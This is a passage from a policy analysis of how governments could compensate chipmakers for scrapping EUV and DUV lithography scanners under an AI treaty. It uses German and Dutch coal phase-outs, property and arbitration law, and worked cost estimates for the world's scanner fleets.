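At a carbon price of €30 the owner loses a valuable business, but at €45 the plant would have closed anyway, so the owner loses nothing. In practice a higher carbon price also raises electricity prices, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

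Germany sent the Commission a revised method for RWE's compensation in December 2022, according to Modern Power Systems. By then, RWE had agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030 instead of 2038 for the same €2.6 billion. DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* reports that the Commission approved the payment in December 2023, after finding that the profits RWE would give up measurably exceeded the compensation. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) puts the last instalment in 2030.

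LEAG's plants will close between 2028 and 2038, too far ahead to forecast reliably, so the government split the payment into two parts, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reports in *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. The first part covers costs that early closure causes regardless of the market, such as topping up the incomes of workers who retire early and restoring the mines. The second covers lost profit, calculated by a formula when each plant closes. LEAG will receive less if coal power has become unprofitable by then, and the total cannot exceed €1.75 billion.

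Setting the payment at closure keeps the government from paying for profits that would never have existed, but the owner doesn't know in advance what it will receive. Chipmaking profits also swing widely, so a payment for scanners fixed during the present boom could turn out far too high. A formula for scanners would be harder to write, though, because a treaty that closed most fabs would itself change chip prices, whereas closing LEAG's plants will have a modest effect on the European electricity market.

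The parties concluded the lignite contract in 2021, but it could take effect only after the Commission cleared LEAG's part on 18 November 2025 (Energie-Chronik, *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force*, 2025). A European government that wanted to pay fabs quickly would need the Commission's agreement beforehand.

Germany planned to spend €40 billion on phasing out coal, including payments for workers and investment in the mining regions, according to Balkan Green Energy News. The €4.35 billion for the lignite companies is about 11 percent of that.

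### Ten years' notice in the Netherlands

The Dutch parliament passed a ban on burning coal for electricity in December 2019. The deadline for each of the country's five plants depended mainly on its efficiency. Hemweg, an old Vattenfall plant in Amsterdam, had to stop burning coal by the end of 2019, RWE's Amer plant by the end of 2024, and the three newest plants by the end of 2029. The law provided no general compensation. The minister told parliament that the transition periods were "compensation in kind", because the owners could keep earning until the ban took effect.

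Notice can replace a good deal of cash. The invented factory machine earns $4 million a year for five more years, which is worth $15.2 million today. If a ban takes effect after three years, the owner still collects

4 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³) ≈ $9.9 million,

so its loss falls to about $5.2 million, and five years' notice would remove the loss altogether. A power station built to run for decades loses more, since ten years' notice at the same discount rate preserves a little under two-thirds of the value of 35 years of steady profits.

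Dutch climate targets were set for 2030, so the government could wait until then. A scanner under notice would keep printing AI chips, and its owner would have a strong incentive to run it as hard as possible before the deadline. Long notice therefore suits a treaty meant to address future risks better than one meant to stop an imminent danger.

Hemweg got no transition period, so the government paid Vattenfall €52.5 million under the law's hardship clause. Lexxion's *The Consequences of not Knowing when State Aid is State Aid* explains that the plant couldn't switch to another fuel and qualified because the ban hit it disproportionately hard compared with other plants. Even this small payment led to years of litigation. The Commission approved it in 2020 without deciding whether it was state aid, and in 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the approval for that reason. The Court of Justice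 later agreed, according to Lexxion's *The Commission May Authorise a Public Measure*.

In January 2022 the government also suddenly limited coal plants to 35 percent of their capacity. It intended to keep the limit for three years but dropped it that June, during the gas crisis. This time it compensated two owners. Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet verbod op kolen bij elektriciteitsproductie* (2024), a letter from the climate minister to parliament, lists €331.8 million for RWE and €165.3 million for Uniper. Onyx, which owned a third plant, received nothing because the minister concluded that its losses came from its own decision to extend maintenance. The three companies had asked for €1.9 billion, as Shaw (2023) reported in *Dutch Government to pay RWE €331m in compensation*, and got about a quarter of it. In April 2026 the Commission decided that the two payments were not state aid,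 according to MLex's *Dutch money for coal plant operators isn't state aid, EU Commission says* (2026).

The Onyx plant had nearly closed under a separate government offer. S&P Global (2021) reported that its owner, the investment firm Riverstone, was offered up to €212.5 million to shut it within two months of meeting certain conditions. It also reported that expected profits from coal power for 2022 were at a record high. The plant stayed open, and its owner later claimed compensation for the production limit instead.

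The table compares these terms by payment per unit of plant capacity. The figures for lignite and the Dutch plants are approximate, and the lignite payment also covers mines and workers.

| Plant | What the owner gave up | Payment (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|
| German hard coal, first auction | Coal, from 2021 | 66,000 |
| German hard coal, third auction | Coal, from 2022 | 103,000 |
| German lignite | Coal, in stages to 2038 | about 250,000 |
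| Hemweg | Coal, at once | about 80,000 |
| Onyx | Coal, within months (the plant stayed open) | up to 290,000 offered |
| Eemshaven (RWE), production limit | Much of its output, for under six months | about 210,000 |
| Eemshaven and MPP3, ban | Coal, from 2030 | 0 |

RWE received about three times as much per megawatt for limiting production in the Netherlands for less than six months as the average German owner had received for giving up coal permanently. Most of the difference comes from timing. The German owners bid in September 2020, when coal power was barely profitable, and the Dutch limit took effect when it was more profitable than it had been for years. Owners accept less money when business is bad, and the chip business is now very good.

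How much a company asks for also depends on whether it has competitors. RWE gave up Westfalen E for no more than €150,000 per megawatt, the highest successful bid in the first auction. For Eemshaven, a plant of similar age and design, it claimed €1.4 billion from the Dutch state, or roughly €900,000 per megawatt. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in value, because the plants sold into different markets and Eemshaven could also burn wood. But a company that bids too high in an auction loses, so it has a reason to ask for less that it doesn't have in court.

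### When European property law requires payment

RWE and Uniper sued the Dutch state, arguing that it had invited them to build the plants. According to BNN Bloomberg (2022), the government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the owners wanted compensation for bad investments. On 30 November 2022 the district court in The Hague ruled that the ban interfered with the companies' property but was lawful without payment. Both companies appealed.

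Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), the appeal judgment in Uniper's case, gives the fullest account of the law. Uniper relied on Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, and the matching article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A state must normally pay owners when it deprives them of property, but need not when it only regulates how the property is used. In both cases, judges look for a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights, and ask whether one owner has to bear an individual and excessive burden. When a state only regulates, the lack of payment is one of several factors they weigh.

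Uniper argued that the ban amounted to expropriation because MPP3 would be worthless after 2029. The court applied a test from an earlier case about a ban on mink farming. Under that test, a measure that ends a business is not expropriation if the owner keeps some economic interest in the assets or some useful purpose for them. The court held that the test applies to the enterprise with all its assets, so the ban would not be expropriation even if the power station itself became worthless. Uniper had a lease of about 79 years on a well-connected site in the port, had built a large energy storage system next door and planned to make hydrogen there. It had also praised the future of its coal sites in its sustainability report.

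On the question of balance, the court assumed for the sake of argument that the plant would have to close, which it called a very serious interference. Uniper still lost, mainly because it could have foreseen the ban when it made its final investment decision in April 2009. A government report in 2005 had warned that a new coal plant would last until about 2050, by which time it would not be allowed to emit any carbon dioxide. In 2007 a minister wrote that investors had to take tougher climate policy into account. The court held that a ban can be foreseeable even if the exact law is not, and that a large professional company bears the risk of betting that a government will not act on its warnings.

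Uniper's best evidence was that ministers had also encouraged coal. In 2003 one minister wrote that an investor must know for certain that a new plant could still run in fifteen years. The court answered that the encouragement had always come with conditions on emissions. The ban would in any case let MPP3 run for about fifteen years. The court gave the ten-year transition some weight, but far less than the early warnings. It also upheld the refusal to pay RWE for the Amer plant, which RWE had already converted largely to wood.

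Germany's nuclear power companies had no such warning. The government extended the lives of their reactors in late 2010, then reversed the decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the companies were entitled to compensation for some of their losses, including money they had invested in reliance on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

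A Dutch or German chipmaker ordered to scrap its scanners would have a stronger case for compensation than Uniper had. The coal ban left the plants standing and their owners free to use another fuel, but a scrapping order would destroy the machines, which looks much more like deprivation of property. Governments have also encouraged investment in chip factories with large subsidies, and few have warned that they might ban the equipment. The state could still argue that the enterprise as a whole would keep its buildings, other tools and older production lines. That argument might work against a company with many kinds of fab, but hardly against one whose only plant depended on the banned machines.

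ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, is in a different position because it sells scanners. The European Court of Human Rights generally treats future income as property only once a company has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. ASML could therefore claim compensation for finished machines it had to destroy, and perhaps for firm orders, but probably not for sales it would have made in later years, which would account for most of its losses.

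If the government clearly warned now that a treaty may one day restrict scanners, compensation claims for machines bought afterwards would be weaker. The warning could be less specific than the law American courts would probably look for. It would cost the government little at first, but it might discourage the investment the subsidies are meant to attract.

### Investment treaties

In 2021 RWE and Uniper had also taken the Netherlands to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body at the World Bank. They relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors claim compensation from states. SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, puts their claims at €2.4 billion in total.

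Neither case reached a decision on whether the Netherlands owed anything. Uniper asked to withdraw in December 2022 because of its bailout by the German government, according to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, and the tribunal closed the case in March 2023. The Netherlands meanwhile sued in Germany, where both companies are based. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an EU investor cannot use such arbitration against an EU state, and in July 2023 Germany's highest civil court applied that rule to RWE. RWE dropped its claim in October, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

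Tribunals often reject this rule, and a government can't tell in advance how they will then decide a case. IISD's *First ICSID award against Germany* (2025) reports that one tribunal ordered Germany to pay €240 million to a group of EU investors after it overhauled its offshore wind rules. The tribunal found that the change had defeated the investors' legitimate expectations and gradually expropriated their projects. The investors have asked an American court, over which EU judges have no authority, to enforce the award. In 2026 another tribunal also accepted jurisdiction over a claim by Irish and German wind investors, but unanimously rejected their demand for €353 million, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026).

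The EU rule does not affect investors from outside the EU. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, a Swiss utility, owns 15.84 percent of the hard-coal plant at Lünen in Germany, which has to close by 2031. The company has brought its own claim, which is still open. In a May 2026 filing, summarised in ICSID's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026), Germany argues that Swiss law already obliged the company to sell its stake, and that offers in 2018 were well below what it had hoped for. If Germany is right, the phase-out may have cost the company little.

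Such claims can continue for years after a state leaves a treaty. Germany withdrew from the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, but Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) notes that existing investments remain protected for another 20 years. States that planned to scrap scanners would have to agree to exclude treaty claims or budget for them.

The Energy Charter Treaty covers only energy, so the owner of a foreign fab would need another agreement to take the host government to arbitration. The United States has no treaty with Ireland that would let Intel do this over its fab there. But Samsung's fabs in Texas are covered by the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, which allows investors to bring such claims and requires compensation for expropriation.

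## What a scrapped scanner would cost its owner: a worked estimate

If a court or government compensated a chipmaker for a scrapped scanner, the amount would depend heavily on how it was calculated. For a three-year-old EUV machine, the methods below give estimates from about $110 million to more than $2.5 billion.

### What scanners sell for

ASML's *Annual Report 2025* counts 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in that year's sales. The company's results put the revenue from them at about €11.6 billion and €12 billion. Measuring and inspection machines would account for the other €0.9 billion of its €24.5 billion in system sales. The average prices are therefore

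EUV: €11.6 billion ÷ 48 ≈ €242 million
DUV: €12 billion ÷ 279 ≈ €43 million.

Four of the EUV machines were the newer High-NA type, which prints finer lines. ASML's revenue from that type rose by about €0.7 billion when sales went from two machines to four, so each probably cost around €350 million. That is about $400 million at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, which is used for all the conversions below. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports the same figure as the top price. On that estimate, the 44 standard machines averaged about €232 million. A complete machine may cost somewhat more, because ASML upgraded many machines in customers' fabs and booked that revenue under services.

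The DUV average covers a wider mix of machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* counts 131 immersion machines among the year's sales. These hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, and are the only DUV type that can print the finest layers of an AI chip. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, values the 90 or so immersion machines that China bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $56 million to $78 million each.

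Owners rarely disclose what they get for used scanners. Few companies can run an EUV machine, and the Dutch government has kept the machines out of China since 2019, so there are probably few buyers. But ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than its revenue for the year, and a chipmaker that did not want to wait might pay close to the new price for a used machine. Buyers would stop paying that much as soon as a treaty banning the machines looked likely, so a scheme based on resale value would have to fix the valuation date early.

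### What the books show

On a five-year schedule of equal write-offs, a three-year-old EUV machine has two-fifths of its cost left:

€242 million × 2/5 ≈ €97 million, or about $111 million.

TSMC writes off its production equipment over no more than five years, whereas Intel lengthened its schedule from five years to eight in 2023. On eight years the same machine would stand at

€242 million × 5/8 ≈ €151 million, or about $174 million.

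Intel would therefore be owed more than 1.5 times as much as TSMC for an identical machine. Neither company would be owed anything for a ten-year-old immersion machine, even if it still printed wafers every day.

### What the scanner earns

To estimate earnings, start with how many wafers the machine can process. ASML rates its current standard EUV model at about 220 wafers an hour. Suppose the machine achieves 70 percent of that over a year, after maintenance, set-up and slower exposures, and that each wafer needs 20 layers printed with EUV light. One scanner then supports

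220 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ÷ 20 ≈ 67,000 finished wafers a year.

Chipmakers keep wafer prices confidential, so this step assumes a price of $20,000 for a wafer on one of the most advanced processes, with half of that left after materials, power, wages and other running costs. The wafers that pass through one scanner would then bring in about $675 million a year after these costs. Five years of that income, at the 10 percent discount rate used for the invented factory machine, would be worth about $2.6 billion, or nine times the price of a new scanner.

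Those figures describe a boom. Under more cautious assumptions, the scanner reaches 60 percent of its rated speed on wafers that need 25 EUV layers and sell for $10,000. It then supports about 46,000 wafers a year, which earn $231 million annually and are worth just under $0.9 billion over five years.

The market can move from one case to the other quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and that the industry's revenue rose 81 percent to $97 billion. The leading DRAM makers use EUV machines too. As with the Dutch coal plants, an owner who made a claim in a good year would ask for several times as much as in a bad one.

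Both estimates credit a single scanner with everything the fab earns on the wafers it processes, which is right only if the scanner is the bottleneck, the step that limits how many wafers the fab can finish. If a fab with 20 EUV scanners can't run them above 70 percent of capacity, losing one cuts its output by a twentieth. If it runs them at 70 percent only because it has no more orders, the other 19 can do all the work at 74 percent, and the loss is close to zero. Each scanner given up uses some of that spare capacity, so the first may cost the owner almost nothing, while the last few cost their full share of the fab's earnings. A payer buying scanners one at a time should expect the price to rise.

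The bottleneck assumption fits 2026 fairly well, since chip production falls short of demand and ASML cannot fill its orders quickly. It would also fit in any year if a treaty took all of a fab's scanners at once.

### The rest of the fab

A fab can't use its other tools without its scanners. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts lithography at nearly 25 percent of the world's spending on chipmaking tools, which means about three dollars of other equipment for each dollar of lithography. At that ratio, scrapping a $278 million EUV scanner would strand other tools that cost about $830 million new. The true figure for an advanced fab is higher, because its lithography budget also buys DUV machines. The building would be stranded too. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that one fab can cost tens of billions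 of dollars to build and equip.

The owner could recover some of this. Tools that etch the wafer or lay down material can move to a line that makes older chips. If one fab closed, its owner could sell them at a reasonable price, but if every EUV fab closed in the same year, so many tools would be for sale that prices would fall.

An owner who claims lost earnings cannot also claim for the stranded tools, just as it cannot also claim the factory machine's book value. The table shows the results for one three-year-old standard EUV scanner, based on the average price of all EUV machines.

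| Basis of payment | $ million |
|---|---|
| Book value, eight-year schedule | 174 |
| Book value, five-year schedule | 111 |
| Price of a new machine | 278 |
| Book value of the scanner and its share of other tools, five-year schedule | about 445 |
| Five years' lost earnings, cautious case | about 880 |
| Five years' lost earnings, boom case | about 2,600 |

The cautious earnings figure is higher than the price of a new machine because the ban stops the owner from ordering a replacement.

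### All the world's EUV machines

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, and it plans to ship more than 60 in 2026, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). That makes about 150 in three years. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* dates commercial use to 2019 and describes early demand as tens of machines a year. If ASML delivered 25 to 50 a year from 2019 to 2023, the fleet will number 280 to 400 at the end of 2026. The estimates below use 350.

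The whole fleet would cost about $97 billion at the price of new machines, or about $39 billion at book value if the average machine is three years old. Based on earnings, it would cost about $307 billion in the cautious case and about $895 billion in the boom case. The boom case implies that these fabs sell about $470 billion of wafers a year, which would have looked absurd a few years ago and is probably still too high for older and slower machines. The cautious case, with sales of about $160 billion, is the safer basis for a budget.

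None of these machines is in China. The bill for an EUV-only treaty would fall on companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, or on whichever governments agreed to compensate them.

### China's immersion machines

China makes its advanced chips on immersion DUV scanners, but public counts don't always separate these from other machines. ASML's head in China said the company had almost 1,400 machines of all kinds there (TMTPost, 2023), most of which must have been older types. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. That figure must cover only immersion machines, because the House Select Committee's figures imply that China took about 245 ASML machines of all types in 2024 alone.

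The committee also reports that China's share of ASML's immersion sales, by number of machines, rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. The Dutch government restricted the three best models in late 2023, and Chinese fabs responded by nearly tripling their orders for the slightly older NXT:1980i, which can still print 7-nanometre chips. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 130 in 2026. If a quarter to a half of them went to China, China's fleet, including some machines from before 2021, would number between 250 and 400. That is consistent with the American Enterprise Institute's figure of "several hundred."

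At $67 million each, the middle of the institute's range, 300 machines would cost about $20 billion new, and their book value is about $8 billion. Lost earnings are harder to estimate. The institute calculates that an immersion scanner could make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. The dozen or so most critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip need two to four passes each. At 70 percent of the maximum and three passes a layer, one scanner can support about 47,000 wafers a year. If each wafer earns $2,000 after running costs, which is a guess, the scanner earns about $93 million a year. Over five years that is worth about $350 million, or $106 billion for the fleet.

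| | All EUV machines | China's immersion machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number (range) | 350 (280–400) | 300 (250–400) |
| At new prices | $97 billion | $20 billion |
| At book value | $39 billion | $8 billion |
| Five years' lost earnings, cautious | $307 billion | $106 billion |

The earnings figure probably understates what China would want for the machines that print AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 5-nanometre process at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with as few as 20 percent of the chips working. Such a production line may earn nothing by ordinary accounting, but the government supports it because China cannot buy the same chips freely abroad, so paying to scrap its machines would be like paying to scrap a missile that the state still wants.

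A partial buyout would also achieve little. Huawei, SMIC's main customer for AI chips, aims to have 1.6 million of them printed in 2026. If about 80 chips fit on a wafer and only 20 percent work, that takes 100,000 wafers, which would keep two or three immersion scanners fully occupied on the figures above. This estimate leaves out the less critical layers and may be several times too low, but even ten times as many scanners would be fewer than 30 out of 300. Buying nine-tenths of the fleet could therefore leave Huawei's output unchanged, as the owners of the remaining scanners would know.

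The table leaves out immersion machines outside China, which can print AI chips in the same way. It would be hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept a treaty that scrapped only China's machines.

### Set against Nunn–Lugar

The Pentagon's threat-reduction programme cost a little over $10 billion in its first 25 years. Replacing the world's EUV machines would cost almost ten times that, and compensating their owners for lost earnings would cost about thirty times as much, even in the cautious case. The roughly $2.4 billion that Congress appropriated for eliminating long-range weapons in the four former Soviet republics would buy nine new EUV scanners. The only estimate below the programme's total is the $8 billion book value of China's immersion fleet, and owners are least likely to accept book value as the basis for payment.

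### How service bans change the price

A scanner needs its manufacturer's support long after delivery. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often does it on site. ASML also has a repair centre in China. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A government that can stop this servicing can therefore shorten the life of a scanner it does not own.

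The United States may soon try to do so on a large scale. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, aims to bring Dutch and Japanese export controls into line with American ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would have directed American officials to press allies to require licences for servicing equipment at listed Chinese fabs and to refuse every application. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) kept the licence requirement but dropped the automatic refusal.

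The softer approach has survived. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Under the bill, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, and allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. The bill was not yet law on 4 December.

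The Dutch government opposes the bill, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed its position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The US still has some leverage because, according to ASML's former chief executive, the company can service most machines in China but can't use American-made spare parts that fall under export controls. JP Morgan estimates that in the worst case ASML could lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines (Pascoe, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, 2026).

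At the $93 million a year above, five years of earnings are worth about $350 million if servicing continues, and about $85 million if the scanner fails a year after servicing stops. An owner who thinks the two outcomes equally likely would value the scanner at about $220 million, 38 percent less than if servicing were certain. Nobody has yet refused a licence, and the discount would mostly disappear if American officials granted most of them.

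A ban on sales, by contrast, makes each scanner a Chinese fab already has harder to give up, because the fab cannot buy another. It also lowers the price owners elsewhere can get for theirs, because it shuts out the country that bought most of ASML's immersion machines in 2024. A government that wanted to buy out Chinese scanners cheaply would do better to restrict servicing than sales, and the MATCH Act restricts both.

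Owners could also get around a service ban by stripping some machines for parts to keep others running. The AI Futures Project notes that China's experimental EUV machine reportedly contains components from older ASML machines, so engineers there already know how to do this. Owners would then offer the stripped machines to a buyback first, so the payer would need to check that each scanner was complete and working before paying for it.

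### Chinese-made scanners

The effect of buying out China's scanners would depend on how soon Chinese companies could replace them. Tom's Hardware reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, is building the country's first immersion scanners and that five are due in 2026. That is less than 4 percent of the number ASML ships in a year. Each scanner also needs a specialised light source, a light-sensitive film and a machine to apply the film, and foreign suppliers lead in all three.

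The AI Futures Project forecasts that Chinese scanners able to make 7-nanometre chips will enter large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038, most likely around 2035, and that EUV machines will follow in the late 2030s or later. It measures how long ASML or the rest of the industry took to get from one stage to another and adds that time to the date when China reached the first stage. For example, 30 years passed between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. China's main scanner company started in 2002, so adding 30 years gives 2032. The method relies only on ASML's history. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends, hire its former staff and take its machines apart, and increasingly capable AI could speed up the research. But China has missed its own targets before, including a 2015 plan's target of domestic immersion scanners by 2025.

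If 2035 is about right, scrapping the fleet now would gain roughly nine years of delay. At the new price of $20 billion, that is about $2.2 billion per year. The payment could shorten the delay, though, because the fabs that received it would have a strong reason to spend it on Chinese replacements. Even the $8 billion book value is about eight times the registered capital Aishengna started with. The ozone fund had a similar problem when CFC production restarted outside the plants it had paid to dismantle. A buyout of foreign scanners would need a matching ban on building domestic ones, with inspectors in the scanner factories as well as the fabs.

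## Who could pay fabs and states, and by what scheme

The six programmes that paid for destruction or closure differ in nearly every term of the bargain.

| Programme | Who paid | What the money covered | Basis of the price | Timing of payment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Lugar | United States, with some work by recipients | Destruction and verification | Contractors' costs | As work went on, in phases from 2003 | Two large projects destroyed nothing; Russia ended the arrangement |
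| Uranium, bombers and reactors | American power companies, Russia, the United States | Asset value; replacement heat and power | Market formula or bargaining | On delivery, or as new plants went up | Price disputes stopped shipments; reactors closed 8 to 10 years late |
| Chemical weapons | Owners, with donors for some states | Destruction and verification | Cost of the work | As work went on, unless donors froze the money | Deadlines slipped by ten years or more |
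| Ozone fund | Industrialised states, on a fixed scale | Producers' lost earnings; new equipment for users | Audit, then bargaining | Yearly, after verification | Illegal production after the last payment |
| Huawei equipment | United States | Replacement and disposal | Price catalogue and invoices | After carriers sent invoices | The first budget covered 38 percent of costs |
| Coal plants | Germany; the Netherlands mostly gave notice | Part of lost earnings | Auction or negotiation | In instalments for lignite | Few bidders in later auctions; a four-year wait for EU approval |

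In every row of the table except the uranium sale, the owner already had, or would soon have, a legal duty to give something up. That kept prices down, most visibly in the first German coal auction. Payers lost influence once they had paid, as the United States did at the Mayak storehouse and the ozone fund did in China.

Scanners would be harder to buy out than anything in the table, mainly because their owners earn so much from them. SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, turned 80 percent of its revenue into operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Samsung's chip business made 106.5 trillion won, or about $80 billion, in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Together the two businesses earned well over ten times as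 much in that quarter as the Pentagon spent on threat reduction in 25 years. Some of that profit would survive a ban, since flash memory needs no EUV light, but an offer based on the price of a machine would hardly tempt such owners. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, more than three-quarters of what it would cost to replace every EUV scanner in the world.

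Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, compares AI with the chemicals that the ozone treaty banned. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), he puts the CFC market at around $10 billion and Nvidia's shares at $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares yearly sales with a company's total value. But the gap in sales is still large, since Samsung's chip revenue for that one quarter was about $110 billion.

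The payer and the owner would also often be rivals in the same industry, with American taxpayers compensating Chinese chipmakers, or Chinese taxpayers compensating TSMC. A scrapped scanner would yield no product like reactor fuel that could be sold to cover part of the bill.

### When a state would join

A state gains from signing a scrapping treaty if

payment it receives + value to it of the others' restraint > its own loss.

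A state's loss from scrapping its scanners includes its companies' earnings and any military or political weight that chipmaking gives it. Suppose, with invented figures, that scrapping would cost state A $100 billion and state B $120 billion. A fears B's AI and values B's scrapping at $160 billion, so A would gain $60 billion if both scrapped and could pay B up to that much. A would have to pay only if B valued A's scrapping at less than B's own $120 billion loss.

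| Value to B of A's restraint ($ billion) | B's gain without payment | Least B would accept | Most A would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | +10 | 0 | 60 | Both scrap, and no money changes hands |
| 70 | −50 | 50 | 60 | Both scrap if A pays 50 to 60 |
| 50 | −70 | 70 | 60 | No deal |

The naval powers of 1922 fall roughly in the top row. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which named the warships each power had to scrap. The powers did not pay one another. With AI, a government could reach the top row more easily if it accepted Scher's argument that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as well as its enemies, because it would then see some benefit in scrapping its own machines. Scher concedes that AI, unlike nuclear or chemical weapons, is not yet universally seen as dangerous.

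The others' restraint gives B a reason to join only if they would abandon it should B refuse. If A had already scrapped its scanners unconditionally, B would enjoy the $70 billion benefit either way, and would want at least $120 billion to join instead of $50 billion. A might still pay, since B's scrapping is worth $160 billion to it, but A would end up $60 billion worse off than with no treaty. The United States and China could each credibly threaten to resume production, because neither would want to be the only one without chips. A treaty would probably survive without a smaller country such as South Korea or the Netherlands, so the others' restraint alone gives such a country less reason to sign.

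Economists have studied the same bargain in climate treaties, where they call such transfers side payments. Sælen's *Side-payments* reviews this work and finds broad agreement that transfers help when countries differ a good deal and do little when they are alike. A later paper showed that the best-known result, by Scott Barrett, holds only within a very narrow range of assumptions. Countries differ greatly in what they would lose by scrapping scanners, so transfers may help a treaty on scrapping them.

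Much of this literature uses a rule from Chander and Tulkens for dividing the cost. Each country has its extra costs covered and contributes to the total in proportion to its share of the benefits. In the middle row of the table, the costs come to $220 billion and the benefits to $230 billion, of which A has $160 billion. A's share of the costs is

220 × 160/230 ≈ $153 billion.

Scrapping its own machines costs A $100 billion of its share, so it pays B the other $53 billion, and both gain slightly. Under this rule, those who benefit most pay most. In climate models, this sometimes means that poor and vulnerable countries compensate rich ones. Under an AI treaty, the governments most worried about superintelligence would pay most, which would give every government a reason to play down its worries.

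Sælen also simulated how a climate club might grow if its members paid newcomers just enough to join. Each member had to spend 1 percent of its national income on cutting emissions. When the worldwide benefits were twice the costs and only the founders paid, the United States, China and the European Union together attracted 85 more members, for $115 billion a year. No one or two of the three could attract them without the others. If newcomers helped pay for later ones, the United States and the European Union were enough. Japan stayed out of the three-founder club because it would have wanted $48 billion. When the benefits were three times the costs, the United States could start a lasting club by itself.

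The simulation is too optimistic a guide to scanners because it assumes that polluting industries do not move to countries outside the club. A chipmaking country that stayed out would do better with each country that joined. If Taiwan and the United States scrapped their EUV machines, South Korea's would be worth far more, and South Korea could demand a far larger payment to scrap them. The large chipmaking countries would therefore have to sign together, with none bound until all had joined.

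### Compensation on a schedule or for lost profit

Nobody appears to have published an assessment of payment schemes for scanners, so the judgements in the rest of this comparison are inferred from the six programmes, fishing boat buybacks, and rough estimates of what scanners cost and earn.

Under a compensation scheme, governments would order owners to scrap their machines and pay them compensation required by law. A fixed schedule could offer the price of a new machine, less a tenth for each year of age. A three-year-old EUV scanner would earn its owner about $195 million, and the whole fleet would cost about $68 billion if its average age were three years. Officials could apply the schedule in weeks, because ASML knows what it delivered and when. But $195 million is less than a quarter of the earnings the owner would give up over five years, even on cautious assumptions.

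Paying for lost profit would come closer to the owner's real loss and cost about $307 billion on those assumptions. It would also lead to years of argument. India and the ozone fund spent four years on such a calculation for a much simpler industry. Because the treaty itself would raise chip prices, the two sides could not even agree on which profits to compare. A better compromise might be a schedule that paid a fixed multiple of the price of a new machine, because the parties would have to argue about the multiple only once.

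A generous multiple would make it profitable to buy machines in order to scrap them. Limited supply reduces this risk for new EUV scanners, since ASML expects its planned capacity to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). The risk is greater with old DUV machines, because an owner could bring one out of storage and claim payment for scrapping it. A cut-off date based on when a fab had the machine installed and running would deal with both problems. A cut-off based on order dates would be too loose, because some customers have already told ASML that they are interested in machines for 2029 and 2030, according to the Chinese financial news report *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (金融界, 2026).

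Governments would save money by announcing the date early. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). If shipments of EUV machines grew at that rate from 60 in 2026, fabs would add about 180 machines over 2027 and 2028, which would add $50 billion to the bill at new prices.

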